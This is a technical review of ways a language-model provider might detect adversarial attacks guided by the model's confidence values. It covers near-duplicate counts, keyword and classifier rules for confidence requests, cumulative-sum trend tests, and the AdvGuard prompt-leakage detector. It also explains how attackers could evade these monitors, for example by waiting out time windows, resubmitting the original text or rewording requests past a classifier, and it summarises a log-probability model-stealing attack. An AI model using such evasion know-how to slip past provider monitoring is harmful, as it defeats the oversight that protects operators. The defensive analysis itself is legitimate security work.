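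The formula assumes that matches are independent, but real queries come in clusters. Someone who has asked one question about a broken printer is likely to ask another. Requiring five matches protects this person from being flagged over coincidental matches, but they could still be flagged for asking repeatedly about the same printer.

### How often ordinary users repeat themselves

*MeanCache* (Gill, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant figure for an account-based rule. On average, 31% of a participant's queries closely resembled at least one of their own earlier queries. The researchers recruited 20 regular ChatGPT users, including professors and graduate students, and gave each a program that searched the user's own history for similar queries. The histories covered 332 days on average and contained about 27,000 queries in total.

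A rule that flags any match within an account could flag nearly a third of an honest person's queries. The sample is small and mostly academic, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere. It also covers long histories, so the share of queries that repeat one from the last hour is presumably much lower.

Exact repetition between different people is less common. In *InstCache*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from people given free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. After removing very short answers and identical queries from the same internet address, they found only 3.7% of opening queries were repeats. The removed queries, which include tests and retries, are the ones an account-based rule would apply to, so this figure is a poor guide to repetition within an account.

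When Zou and colleagues matched the English queries by embedding, 22.0% had a match at a threshold of 0.90 and 17.7% at 0.95. They then used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to check whether the queries in each pair would have similar answers. This check rejected 30% of the matches at 0.90 and 34% at 0.95. In one rejected pair, one query was about Alan Turing's views on consciousness and the other was about Hugh Everett's.

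The stricter threshold thus left mismatches as a slightly larger share of the remaining matches. By these figures, genuine matches fell from about 15.4% of queries to 11.7%, while mismatches fell only from 6.6% to 5.9%. The embedding model was small and fairly old, and a larger, newer one might do better, but a higher threshold does not necessarily remove mainly bad matches.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports similar levels of repetition in 197,217 single-question conversations held between November 2024 and April 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average and by 26.5% in the worst month. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Visitors like to test models with well-known puzzles,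 such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", so different people probably send the same prompt more often there than on most services.

Automated use produces far more repetition than human use. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. In a larger release of WildChat, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) filtered out frequently repeated wording, which reduced the number of English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830, a drop of 76%.

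Much of this traffic looks like ordinary work. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces large spikes in WildChat to identical templates for tasks such as translation and picking out names in text, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) mentions programs that label data or generate images. WildChat was free, so it may have attracted more automated use than a paid chat service would, but a provider that sells programmers access to its models should still expect a lot of automated use.

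### Choosing the count and the window

These measurements rule out flagging an account for a single match. They also suggest that a higher similarity threshold would not help much, because exact repeats have a similarity of 1 and would pass any threshold. Requiring several matches within a short period would help more.

A hypothetical rule might flag an account when a query has ten near-duplicates among the account's queries from the past hour. Participants in Gill and colleagues' study averaged roughly four queries a day, so most would rarely come close to this limit. If the rule matched all the attack's versions of a query, the confidence-guided attack would trigger it at the 11th query, well before the end of an average successful attack, even on a yes/no question. Raising the limit to 50 matches would spare more legitimate users, but the average attack on a yes/no question would then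 finish without triggering the rule.

Batch jobs are the main difficulty, because any limit on the number of matches that is low enough to catch an attack of 51 queries would also flag a template used 81,196 times. Removing the fixed instructions before comparing queries should help, because a company that classifies 10,000 different reviews would then have 10,000 different texts, while an attacker would still have many versions of one. This seems the most useful adjustment for text, although none of the studies above tests it. A developer who tests a product with small variations of one review would still look like an attacker.

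An attacker who knows the window can also wait for it to pass. Chen and colleagues calculated that if a provider stored queries for 100 hours, their best evasive attack would need more than a year to avoid all 97 flags. But under the invented rule, a text attacker could send ten queries, wait an hour and repeat, completing a 51-query attack in about five hours. With a one-day window, the same attack would take five days. A longer window would slow the attacker further, but each new query would have more earlier ones to match, and honest users would have more time to repeat themselves.

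## Detecting requests for confidence values

The second rule detects users who ask the model how confident it is, and it does not require storing earlier queries. The main difficulty is recognising the request, because an attacker can get a confidence value from a model in several ways, including one that involves no request.

### Forms of request

| Method | Invented example | Where it appears |
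|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | "Is this review positive? Say how sure you are, from 0 to 100." | Text of the query |
| Structured output | An answer template with a number field named "confidence" | Template sent with the query |
| Log-probability setting | A setting that tells the service to return token scores | API settings |
| Repeated sampling | The same review sent 20 times, so that the sender can count the answers | Only in the series of queries |

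Requests in the prompt vary the most. Obadinma and Zhu compared four versions, the simplest of which produces an answer such as "A, 80%". With the others, the model is asked to reason first, to rate each step of its reasoning, or to answer several times so that a program can average the ratings. A user can also make the request only once, at the start of a conversation ("end every answer with a number for how sure you are").

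A rule for confidence requests has to read the fixed instructions and the earlier messages, because the request is often there. This conflicts slightly with the near-duplicate rule, which works best on the newest message alone. An operator who runs both rules therefore needs to keep these parts of the query separate.

With structured output, a developer sends a template for the answer, with fields such as a label and a number, and the model fills it in. A program can easily search the field names, but developers can choose any names they like. A search for "confidence" would miss a field named "c", and it would flag an economics application with a field named "consumer_confidence".

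The log-probability setting returns numbers that a program can convert into ordinary probabilities. If the token "positive" has a log-probability of −0.22, its probability is e^(−0.22), or about 80%.

Repeated sampling needs no special wording or setting, though some services have a setting called *n* that requests several answers to one query. If a service accepts a large *n*, a user could request 20 samples in a single query, and a rule that counts queries would not detect the repetition. Honest developers also sample repeatedly, because taking the most common answer can improve accuracy.

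### Logging the log-probability setting

A request for log-probabilities is the easiest kind of confidence request to detect. In the API that OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes, a program must add "message.output_text.logprobs" to a list of extra outputs to get them. The operator can check for this item without reading the user's text, so there is no wording to misinterpret.

But the setting is becoming less useful to attackers, because several large providers have stopped returning log-probabilities from many of their newer models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the setting whenever the model reasons before it answers. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those models return no log-probabilities, but they can turn it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which apparently makes the values available.

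In July 2025, Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*), but it later withdrew them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer complained that a classification program had worked until the service suddenly began rejecting the log-probability setting. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*) and was told that it was intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

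xAI's *Inference API* states that Grok 4.20 and newer models ignore the setting for the scores of alternative tokens. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings as ignored when a program written for OpenAI's API connects to Claude. Spring, a software library for connecting programs to models, still offers the setting for DeepSeek's chat API, though this doesn't establish that DeepSeek returns the values. Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can read its log-probabilities directly.

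A request for log-probabilities doesn't mean that the user received any. Because xAI and Anthropic ignore the setting without raising an error, an old program could keep sending it for years and never get a value back. Values can also be missing when a service supports the setting. *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes a developer who wanted log-probabilities as a confidence signal for classification labels but received an empty list whenever structured output was on. A reply in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response* explains that OpenAI's older interface may also return none in some cases. An operator should therefore record whether the service returned any values, since values that were never returned can't have guided an attack.

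### What changed after the 2024 extraction attack

Log-probabilities can also reveal part of the model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used them to copy the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list has 1,024 entries, as ada's does, the scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. An attacker who collects more than 1,024 sets of scores will find that the number of independent patterns stops growing at 1,024, which reveals the length of the list. The patterns also reveal the layer's weights, apart from a mathematical transformation that the attack can't undo.

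OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities only for the five most likely tokens. To see the rest, the researchers used logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the score of chosen tokens. They pushed four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token, and worked out the original scores from the differences. Copying ada's final layer took up to 20 million queries.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, although the paper does not specify how. Carlini and colleagues suggested several defenses, including removing logit bias, adding noise to the scores, and limiting the number of logit-bias queries for any one prompt. They also suggested refusing queries that use logit bias and log-probabilities together, while still allowing each separately. This would not prevent the attack but would make it about ten times more expensive. OpenAI had already banned a similar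 combination in 2023 involving *echo*, a setting that let users see log-probabilities for the tokens in their own prompts.

An operator whose service still offers both settings could log their combined use as a separate warning sign. The combination is a more specific sign than a request for log-probabilities alone, although developers have legitimate reasons to use each setting.

The removal of log-probabilities from newer models may have little to do with this attack. Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini more than a year after the paper appeared, and the forum reply about their withdrawal gives no reason. A commenter in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* notes that OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked them since the first one, o1-preview.

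Removing log-probabilities makes the second rule harder to use. In the same discussion, a developer who can no longer get them asks for "any other methods for confidence scoring". The obvious alternative is to ask the model in words how confident it is, so honest developers who lose access to log-probabilities are likely to start sending requests that the rule treats as suspicious.

### Keyword rules

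Suppose an operator flags every query that contains "confidence", "confident", "certainty" or "probability". The table shows how this rule would treat six invented prompts:

| Prompt | Asks how sure the model is? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this review positive? Give your confidence as a percentage." | Yes | Correct match |
| "Positive or negative? Add high, medium or low for how sure you are." | Yes | Missed |
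| "Label this review and give the odds that you're right." | Yes | Missed |
| "What does a 95% confidence interval mean?" | No | False match |
| "Draft a confidential memo about the merger." | No | False match |
| "How positive is this review, from 0 to 100?" | No | No match |

A search for "confident" also matches a memo containing "confidential", which searching for whole words would fix. The operator could add "how sure" and "odds" to the list of search terms, but "How sure are historians that Troy existed?" would then match. Each added term brings more false matches, and the operator would need a version of the list in every language the service supports.

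Pasted text causes more false matches. For example, the rule can match a request to summarize an article about investor confidence, even though the user has not asked about the model's confidence. If the application keeps instructions and pasted text separate, the rule can check the instructions alone, but in an ordinary chat both usually arrive in the same message.

The last prompt in the table is the most awkward case because it asks about the review, not the model, so the rule correctly ignores it. But if changing one word lowers the answer from 85 to 60, an attacker learns roughly what a stated confidence would have revealed. A longer list of keywords wouldn't solve this, because ordinary applications constantly ask models to rate essays, products and job candidates. Like the comparison attack that Zhang and colleagues tested, this prompt guides the attacker without mentioning confidence.

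### A trained classifier

Formento and colleagues give no design, training data or accuracy figure for the classifier they suggest. An operator could train a small model on labelled prompts, or use a language model to check whether each prompt tells the assistant to state how sure it is of its own answer. Either should work better than a keyword list on the first five prompts in the table, and a language model could also classify prompts in other languages. Both methods would add computation to every query, which could be substantial with a large model.

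The sixth prompt would still pass because it contains no request for a confidence value. The operator could broaden the classifier to cover any request for a score, but the classifier would then flag every application that requests ratings.

Forecasting questions are also hard to classify. A user who asks "What is the chance of an interest-rate cut in March?" is requesting the probability of an event, but the answer also indicates how sure the model is. Two careful people might label this prompt differently, so a classifier's measured accuracy would depend partly on how many such prompts the test contained and how the testers labeled them.

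An attacker could also try rewording the request until the classifier passes it. This is essentially the attack that the rule is meant to detect, with the classifier as the new target. It should be harder here because users don't normally see the output of a provider's internal checks. But if the provider immediately refuses every flagged query, the attacker learns the classifier's decision from each refusal.

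A program could check the answers instead of the requests, looking for a number or rating that repeatedly appears in the same position. However the attacker words the request, the value has to come back in some form. This check would catch the sixth prompt as well as a request made much earlier in the conversation. It would also flag harmless prices, star ratings and exam marks, and an attacker could evade it by asking the model to express its confidence as the name of a fruit. Formento and colleagues did not test this kind of check either.

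### Why honest users ask for confidence

The most direct evidence of ordinary use is that at least two of the developers who complained about missing log-probabilities were building classifiers. A company that uses a model to sort customer messages might ask for a confidence value with every message so that it can send the doubtful ones to a person. A hospital could do the same with patients' descriptions of their symptoms, so that a nurse reads the uncertain cases first.

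Formento and colleagues list further uses, including risk assessment, answering only when the model is sure enough, and limiting the effects of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Obadinma and Zhu add that industry systems already use stated confidence, and their own tests cover medical, legal and general questions. These are good reasons to expect legitimate requests, but they don't show how common such requests are.

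Confidence values are useful for these purposes only if they are reasonably accurate, and researchers have to request a lot of them to find out. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the answers into M groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

ECE = (n₁/n) × |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_M/n) × |acc_M − conf_M|

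Here n is the total number of answers, n₁ is the number in the first group, acc₁ is the share of that group that is correct, and conf₁ is its average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. The first 60 have an average confidence of 0.90 and 85% are correct, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 65% are correct. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.05 in both groups, so the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05.

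Formento and colleagues measured this error before attacking the models, usually on 500 examples. They also compared stated confidence with repeated sampling:

| Task | LLaMA-3-8B, stated confidence | LLaMA-3-8B, repeated sampling | GPT-4o, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| News topics | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Yes/no reasoning | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence was much more accurate than LLaMA-3-8B's on reviews and news, but much less accurate on yes/no questions. Because confidence values that work for one task may not work for another, a developer has good reason to test them on hundreds of examples before relying on them. This testing would appear in the log as hundreds of confidence requests from one account.

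A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidence values are useful. A model that is right 60% of the time could state a confidence of 60% for every answer and have an error of zero, but nobody could use those values to pick out the doubtful answers. LLaMA-3-8B came fairly close to this on the yes/no questions, with an error of 0.05 but an AUC of only 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. A company that wants to send doubtful cases to people would also have to test how well the values separate right answers from wrong ones.

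### Whether to block or degrade the values

Formento and colleagues prefer not to block or degrade stated confidence, even though they conclude that the feature "may be at odds with robustness". Their results suggest that a block would help only partly. In tests of LLaMA-3-8B on film reviews, SSPAttack, which uses only the model's labels, still succeeded about half as often as the confidence-guided attack. An attacker could also respond to a block by sampling repeatedly or asking for another kind of score.

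Offering less detail may not help much, since the simpler version of the attack, which asks for a single number, still succeeded on 16.7% of film reviews. An attacker can average out random noise added to each value if the noise changes with every query. Averaging 25 repetitions reduces the noise to a fifth of its typical size, whereas a doctor who asks once gets the full error. The noise would at least force the attacker to send more queries, which the near-duplicate rule could then count. Obadinma and Zhu also found that common defences against attacks on stated confidence were largely ineffective or made matters worse.

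These objections apply mainly to general-purpose models. A company that runs a spam filter can withhold its confidence values from senders without harming anyone. In a general assistant, blocking requests for confidence values would take a useful feature from many people and provide only an incomplete defence, so Formento and colleagues seem right to prefer monitoring.

### What a request is worth as evidence

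How suspicious a request for confidence should look depends on how many honest users make one. In terms of odds:

odds of an attack after a request = odds before × (share of attackers who ask ÷ share of honest users who ask)

Suppose 10 of a service's 100,000 accounts are running attacks, and in a given week all 10 attackers and 2% of the honest users ask for confidence values. (These numbers are invented, and Formento and colleagues do not estimate what share of honest users ask.) A request then multiplies the odds that an account is running an attack by 50, but only from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. Even a classifier that detected these requests perfectly would flag about 2,010 accounts, of which about 2,000 would be innocent.

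If half of the attackers used methods that don't mention confidence, the odds that a user who requests confidence values is an attacker would be about 1 in 400, and the rule would miss those five attackers. A user who never makes such a request is therefore only weakly shown to be harmless.

The signal is weaker still on a service for developers. If 30% of honest accounts there belong to applications that ask for confidence values, a request makes an account only about three times as likely to be an attacker's, even if every attacker asks. A request is the strongest evidence on a consumer chat service, where few people have a reason to make one, but even there it would not justify action against an account by itself.

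## Detecting a fall in returned confidence

The third rule looks for confidence values that fall over a series of queries. Formento and colleagues did not define a test for such a fall. To apply the rule, a service would have to:

1. Group the queries that concern the same item, such as one film review.
2. Read a confidence value from each of its own answers.
3. Convert each value into confidence in one fixed label.
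4. Test whether the values fall by more than ordinary variation would explain.

A near-duplicate search can do the grouping if it compares the reviews and not the instructions around them. Reading the confidence values can be difficult because models state them in many forms, often imprecisely.

### Reading confidence from the answers

In the confidence-guided attack, the attacker's program combines many ratings into a score that the service never receives. A service that recognised the format could calculate the score itself, because the attack's second prompt contains the text and the guesses, and the model's answer contains the ratings. But a service that used a simpler summary, such as the average rating, could miss a fall in the score. For example, the model might guess "positive" 16 times and "negative" 4 times, and rate every guess High. If it guesses "positive" 12 times and "negative"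 8 times for the next version of the text, again rating every guess High, the attacker's score for "positive" drops from 0.80 to 0.60 but the average rating doesn't change.

An attacker could also ask for a single answer with a single percentage. That percentage refers to whichever label the model chose, so the service has to convert it. With two labels this is easy, since 70% confidence in "negative" leaves 30% for "positive". With four news topics, 70% confidence in "business" shows only that confidence in "sport" is at most 30%.

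Sometimes a program can't find a readable confidence value in the answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats this problem separately from the accuracy of the values. Among prompts that usually produced readable values, stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 points higher than the confidence implied by the models' token probabilities. A service that used token probabilities to replace missing stated values could therefore record a large fall in confidence when none had occurred.

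The service should compare only confidence values that came from the same kind of request. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared requests for a number from 0 to 100 with requests for one of five labels, such as "certain" or "mostly guessing", and concluded that stated confidence depends on the format and is not a stable property of the model.

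### Coarse and constant values

Even on a scale from 0 to 100, models use few of the available numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of the questions but was right on only 79% of those.

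The values still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.88. But Dai and Wang measured variation across different questions, and slightly edited versions of one question would presumably produce even fewer distinct values. A model might report 95 through a dozen edits and then drop to 85.

The confidence that some smaller models state barely varies. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven models stated a confidence of 95% or more on over 87% of the trials with a readable answer. A detector would find no decline in such answers, but an attacker would get no guidance from them either, so missing the signal does the service little harm. Confidence that is usually constant but occasionally drops is a bigger problem, because a single drop is enough for an attacker to keep an edit but is only weak evidence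 of a trend.

### Testing for a trend

A simple trend test compares every pair of values in the series:

T = (pairs in which the later value is lower) − (pairs in which the later value is higher)

This is the Mann–Kendall test. If the values are in random order, T is usually close to zero. Ten different values form 45 pairs, and a random order would give 33 or more falling pairs (a T of at least 21) only about 4% of the time.

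The test needs a fairly long series. In the film-review example, confidence in the original label runs 0.87, 0.67, 0.22, so the later value is lower in all three pairs. But three values in random order would do this one time in six. Five values that fall at every step would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is one in 120. The coarse scales that models use weaken the test further, because they produce ties, which count as neither falling nor rising.

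The test also ignores the size of each fall. A drop from 0.87 to 0.86 counts as much as a drop from 0.87 to 0.22, although only the larger one would interest an investigator.

### The cumulative-sum test

A cumulative-sum test takes the size of each fall into account. The statistician E. S. Page devised it in 1954 for quality control, where a process can drift without any single measurement looking wrong. The service keeps a running sum S for each item, starts it at zero and updates it after every query:

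S = max(0, S + (baseline − confidence) − k)

The baseline is the normal confidence for the item, which could be the value for the first version. The allowance k is the fall that the service tolerates on each query. Taking the larger of the result and zero prevents a run of high values from offsetting a later fall. The service raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. A higher k or h produces fewer false alarms but delays real ones.

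The table applies the test to the film review, with invented settings of k = 0.1 and h = 0.5:

| Version | Confidence in "positive" | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 0 + 0 − 0.10, raised to zero | 0 |
| "refreshingly" to "blithely" | 0.67 | 0 + 0.20 − 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "look" to "heed" | 0.22 | 0.10 + 0.65 − 0.10 | 0.65 |

The query that flips the label triggers the alarm, so the service can withhold the answer only if it runs the test before sending it. An overnight check of the logs would detect the attack after the attacker already has a text that works.

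### Rejected edits and small falls

Rejected edits, which the table leaves out, can lower the sum. Suppose the attacker tries "blithely" and then nine other synonyms for "refreshingly", all of which leave confidence at 0.87. Each of those nine queries would take 0.10 off the sum, so the first one returns it to zero. The later fall to 0.22 then adds 0.55, which is just enough to raise the alarm. With h = 0.6, the three kept versions alone would raise an alarm, but including the rejected edits would prevent it.

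Rejected edits can also increase the sum. Once the attacker has kept "blithely", they test every synonym for "look" in a text whose confidence is already down to 0.67. If the synonyms don't change the confidence, each query adds 0.10 to the sum and the sixth raises an alarm, possibly before the attacker reaches "heed". If they bring confidence back up to 0.80, each query subtracts 0.03. The sum rises when confidence is below 0.77, which is the baseline minus k, and falls when it is above. Formento and colleagues give scores only for the kept versions of this review, so it isn't clear whether the rejected edits would raise or lower the sum overall.

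Some successful attacks barely lower the returned confidence. In another of their examples, confidence in "positive" fell from 0.60 to 0.50, which changed the label. Every version of that review would have been at most about 0.10 below the baseline, so with k = 0.1 the sum would have stayed at about zero. A text that starts close to the point where the label changes needs only a small fall in confidence, so this test gives the least protection to some of the texts that are easiest to attack.

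An attacker who knew about the test could lower the sum by resubmitting the original text between edits. Each resubmission would subtract another 0.10, but it would also add a match to the near-duplicate rule's count.

### Why a new lowest value is a poor alarm

An operator might be tempted by a simpler rule that raises an alarm whenever confidence reaches a new low for the item. The trouble is that random values keep reaching new lows. Among the first i values in a random series, each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the latest one is a record low with probability 1/i. The average number of record lows in 25 independent values, counting the first, is therefore:

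1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/25 ≈ 3.8

The chance of at least one new low after the first value is 24 in 25, so the rule would flag nearly every series of this length. Ties between coarse values would make new lows somewhat less common. Counting the record lows wouldn't fix the rule, because the film review's kept versions produce only three by the time the label flips, fewer than random values produce on average.

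The attacker's hill climbing relies on much the same signal. The signal works well enough for an attacker, who loses only a few queries by misreading it and keeping a useless edit. A service that misreads it flags an innocent user.

### Harmless causes of falling confidence

How large k should be depends on how much stated confidence varies for harmless reasons. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) changed the wording around fixed factual questions and compared confidence values only where the answers had the same meaning. Stated confidence varied with an average standard deviation of about 0.014 when they reworded the instruction to answer the question, and about 0.087 when they reworded the request for confidence, including its scale.

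An allowance of 0.1 would cover most variation of the first size, but it is barely larger than the second. These figures are averages, so confidence varies more on some questions.

A lasting change to the prompt is worse than random variation. A developer might send the same test review through an application every hour, then edit the template that requests a confidence value. If the new wording lowers the values by 0.15 from then on, each query adds 0.05 to the sum, and the 11th raises an alarm. The test has correctly detected a lasting fall in confidence caused by the developer's edit.

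An update to the model could have the same effect on the hourly test. The provider knows when it changed the model and can restart every baseline on that date. An application operator that uses another company's model may not know, but a fall across many unrelated accounts on the same day would strongly suggest an update.

Batches of different items can also make confidence fall. A company might classify its clearest reviews first and its mixed ones last, so that confidence falls steadily through the batch. Grouping the queries by item should prevent an alarm, unless the service wrongly treats reviews sent with the same instructions as versions of one text.

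Other harmless users make real changes to one text. A writer might tone down a glowing review and ask after each draft how positive it sounds. A developer might test an application's robustness by swapping words until the label changes. The developer's edits lower confidence for the same reason an attacker's do, so a better statistical test on the same values would not distinguish the two.

Services that give more random answers would also need a larger allowance. Formento and colleagues repeated their attack at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's answers more varied. On LLaMA-3-8B, the attack's success rate on film reviews rose from 19.7% to 35.8%, perhaps partly because random changes of label counted as successes. Extra randomness may therefore make a decline in confidence harder to detect without making the attack less successful.

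### Tests on image classifiers

None of the papers discussed here tests the falling-confidence rule on a language model. The closest test is on image classifiers. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) grouped similar images and then tracked the probability of the label that the classifier gave to the first image in each group. This avoids tracking a different label after the classifier's top label changes.

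They used the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. For a series of n values, let r₁ be the correlation between neighbouring values, r₂ the correlation between values two places apart, and so on up to m places. The test calculates:

Q = n(n + 2) × (r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + … + r_m²/(n − m))

A large Q is unlikely if the values are unrelated, so it suggests a pattern over time. That pattern may not be a fall. Because the formula squares the correlations, a steady rise or a regular zigzag can also produce a large Q.

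Lee and colleagues required at least 15 similar queries and flagged a series if chance would produce such a large Q less than 2.5% of the time. They then tested 100 attack sequences, 20 from each of five attacks, and 300 harmless ones, all 50 queries long. The table compares their detector with Blacklight, which uses similarity alone. Each cell shows how many of 100 sequences the detector flagged, first for a set of small images and then for a set of larger ones:

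| Detector | Attacks | Random images | Noisy copies of one image | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Blacklight, standard settings | 100, 100 | 0, 18 | 97, 76 | 100, 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned settings | 53, 41 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This is good evidence that a second test on the probabilities can clear harmless look-alikes without missing attacks. The perfect score is a little surprising, because with a 2.5% cutoff, about five of the 200 look-alike sequences in each set should fail by chance if they all reached the second test. The harmless sequences may also have been fairly easy to clear, since noisy copies arrive in no meaningful order. A camera filming a street at dusk could produce a gradual change in probability without an attacker.

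Lee and colleagues mixed attacks into a longer stream of harmless images. In the larger-image set, an average of 6% of the queries their detector flagged were harmless, compared with 42% for standard Blacklight. Detection took about 20 queries for small images and 45 for larger ones. They also tried an attack designed to evade the similarity check, which failed, but did not try one designed to disguise the pattern in the probabilities.

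Requiring 15 values would seriously limit the test's use on text. A successful confidence-guided attack on a yes/no question tries only about 11 versions on average, so many of these attacks would finish before the test could begin. Image attacks usually run much longer, and their small steps may produce a smoother pattern than word swaps.

Lee and colleagues also describe Boundary Detection, an earlier method that flags accounts with many queries for which the top two labels are almost equally likely. They argue that this warning may come too late, when the attacker is already close to success. On text, the warning might not come at all. For example, the film review's confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.22 in one swap, with no kept version near 0.5.

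Evidence from language models concerns harmfulness scores rather than returned confidence. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) found that a cumulative-sum monitor of these scores missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks and flagged 15.1% of the conversations without one.

The image detector used the classifier's exact probabilities whether or not the attacker could see them, and three of the five attacks used only the labels. A language-model provider could do the same by recording its model's token probabilities for "positive" and "negative" instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. This would avoid the coarse scales and unreadable answers, and it could reveal a decline even when the user never asks for confidence. It would work best for short answers with a fixed set of labels, since a long free-form answer has no single token whose probability the provider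 could track.

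## Telling an attack from ordinary repetition

A similarity match shows that two queries are alike, but not why someone sent both. This mattered less for image classifiers. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) points out that only attackers sent those systems many similar queries, whereas harmless users of language models often send similar requests. A text detector therefore needs a second check to judge whether a group of similar queries looks like an attack.

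Researchers have built two main designs for telling an attack from ordinary repetition. AdvGuard applies a trained classifier to the links between queries in a group, while a cluster monitor passes the text of the group to a language model. Neither has a published test on the confidence-guided attack.

### Honest work that looks like an attack

People who write prompts at work produce many near-duplicates. *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (Desmond and Brachman, 2024) studied how IBM employees edited prompts on an internal platform in 2023. The median session lasted 39 minutes. About nine in ten successive requests changed the prompt, and most of the changes left it at least 70% similar to the previous one. The most common kind of edit kept the prompt's meaning the same, as an attacker's synonym swap is also meant to do.

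Desmond and Brachman chose sessions with at least 20 prompts, most of them edited, so their figures probably overstate how much a typical employee repeats. But the invented rule above, which flags an account for ten near-duplicates in an hour, would probably flag many of these users.

Fiction writers may be even harder to tell from attackers. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) collected 275,635 story requests from WildChat and linked each one to the most similar earlier request, producing 24,291 "edit trees" of related prompts. By the paper's counts, about three quarters of the requests belonged to a tree, and the average tree contained eight or nine requests. Users swapped one character for another, redirected the plot, or changed a few words without altering the story.

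In 94.2% of cases, the linked earlier prompt came from a different conversation. A detector that checks only the current conversation would therefore miss most of this repetition and usually avoid flagging the writers for it, while one that searches the whole account would find nearly all of it.

Users may also repeat a request because the first answer was bad. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) found that programmers who repeat a request to an AI editing tool rarely change the prompt, and when they do, the changes are mostly small.

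### How AdvGuard works

AdvGuard protects system prompts, which can contain instructions that a company wants to keep secret. An attacker can try to extract them with many reworded questions, none of which looks especially suspicious. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. A small language model, trained on examples of prompt theft, gives each new query a risk score. AdvGuard refuses the query if the score is above 0.8.
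2. AdvGuard finds the most similar earlier query in the session and links the two if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. It adds up the similarities of all the links in each group of connected queries.
4. Once a group contains 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total is unusually large compared with the other groups.
5. If it is, a trained classifier examines how the group's queries are linked. If the classifier labels the group an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in that session.

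After a group reaches 30 queries, AdvGuard repeats the last two steps after every ten new queries.

Nayan and colleagues set the similarity threshold in step 2 using 10,000 varied harmless queries. They measured how similar each query was to its second-closest neighbour and chose the value that 80% of these similarities fell below. An operator who changes the embedding model can repeat this calculation, whereas a fixed threshold such as 0.95 might become too strict or too loose without anyone noticing.

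The total in step 3 is close to a count of the queries. Each query links to at most one earlier query, so a group of n queries has n − 1 links. A group of 30 with an average similarity of 0.8 would have a total of 29 × 0.8 = 23.2, and doubling the number of queries would roughly double the total.

Step 4 uses Grubbs' test, which measures how far the largest value lies from the average:

G = (largest score − average score) / standard deviation

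Suppose a session has ten groups. Three score 1, three score 2, three score 3, and the last scores 23.2. The average is 4.12 and the standard deviation is about 6.75, so G is about 2.8. This exceeds the cutoff for ten groups, which is about 2.4 at AdvGuard's 1% significance level, so the large group goes to the classifier. If a user's groups were all fairly large, the average would be higher and no single group would stand out. This test therefore protects people who constantly repeat themselves, which a fixed limit would not.

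The classifier in step 5 also uses the arrangement of the links, which the total leaves out. Four equally strong links have the same total whether they form a chain, in which each query resembles the one before it, or a star, in which four queries all resemble one original. To distinguish them, AdvGuard draws a new diagram in which each link becomes a point, and joins two points if their links share a query. The chain remains a chain, but the star becomes four points that are all joined to one another.

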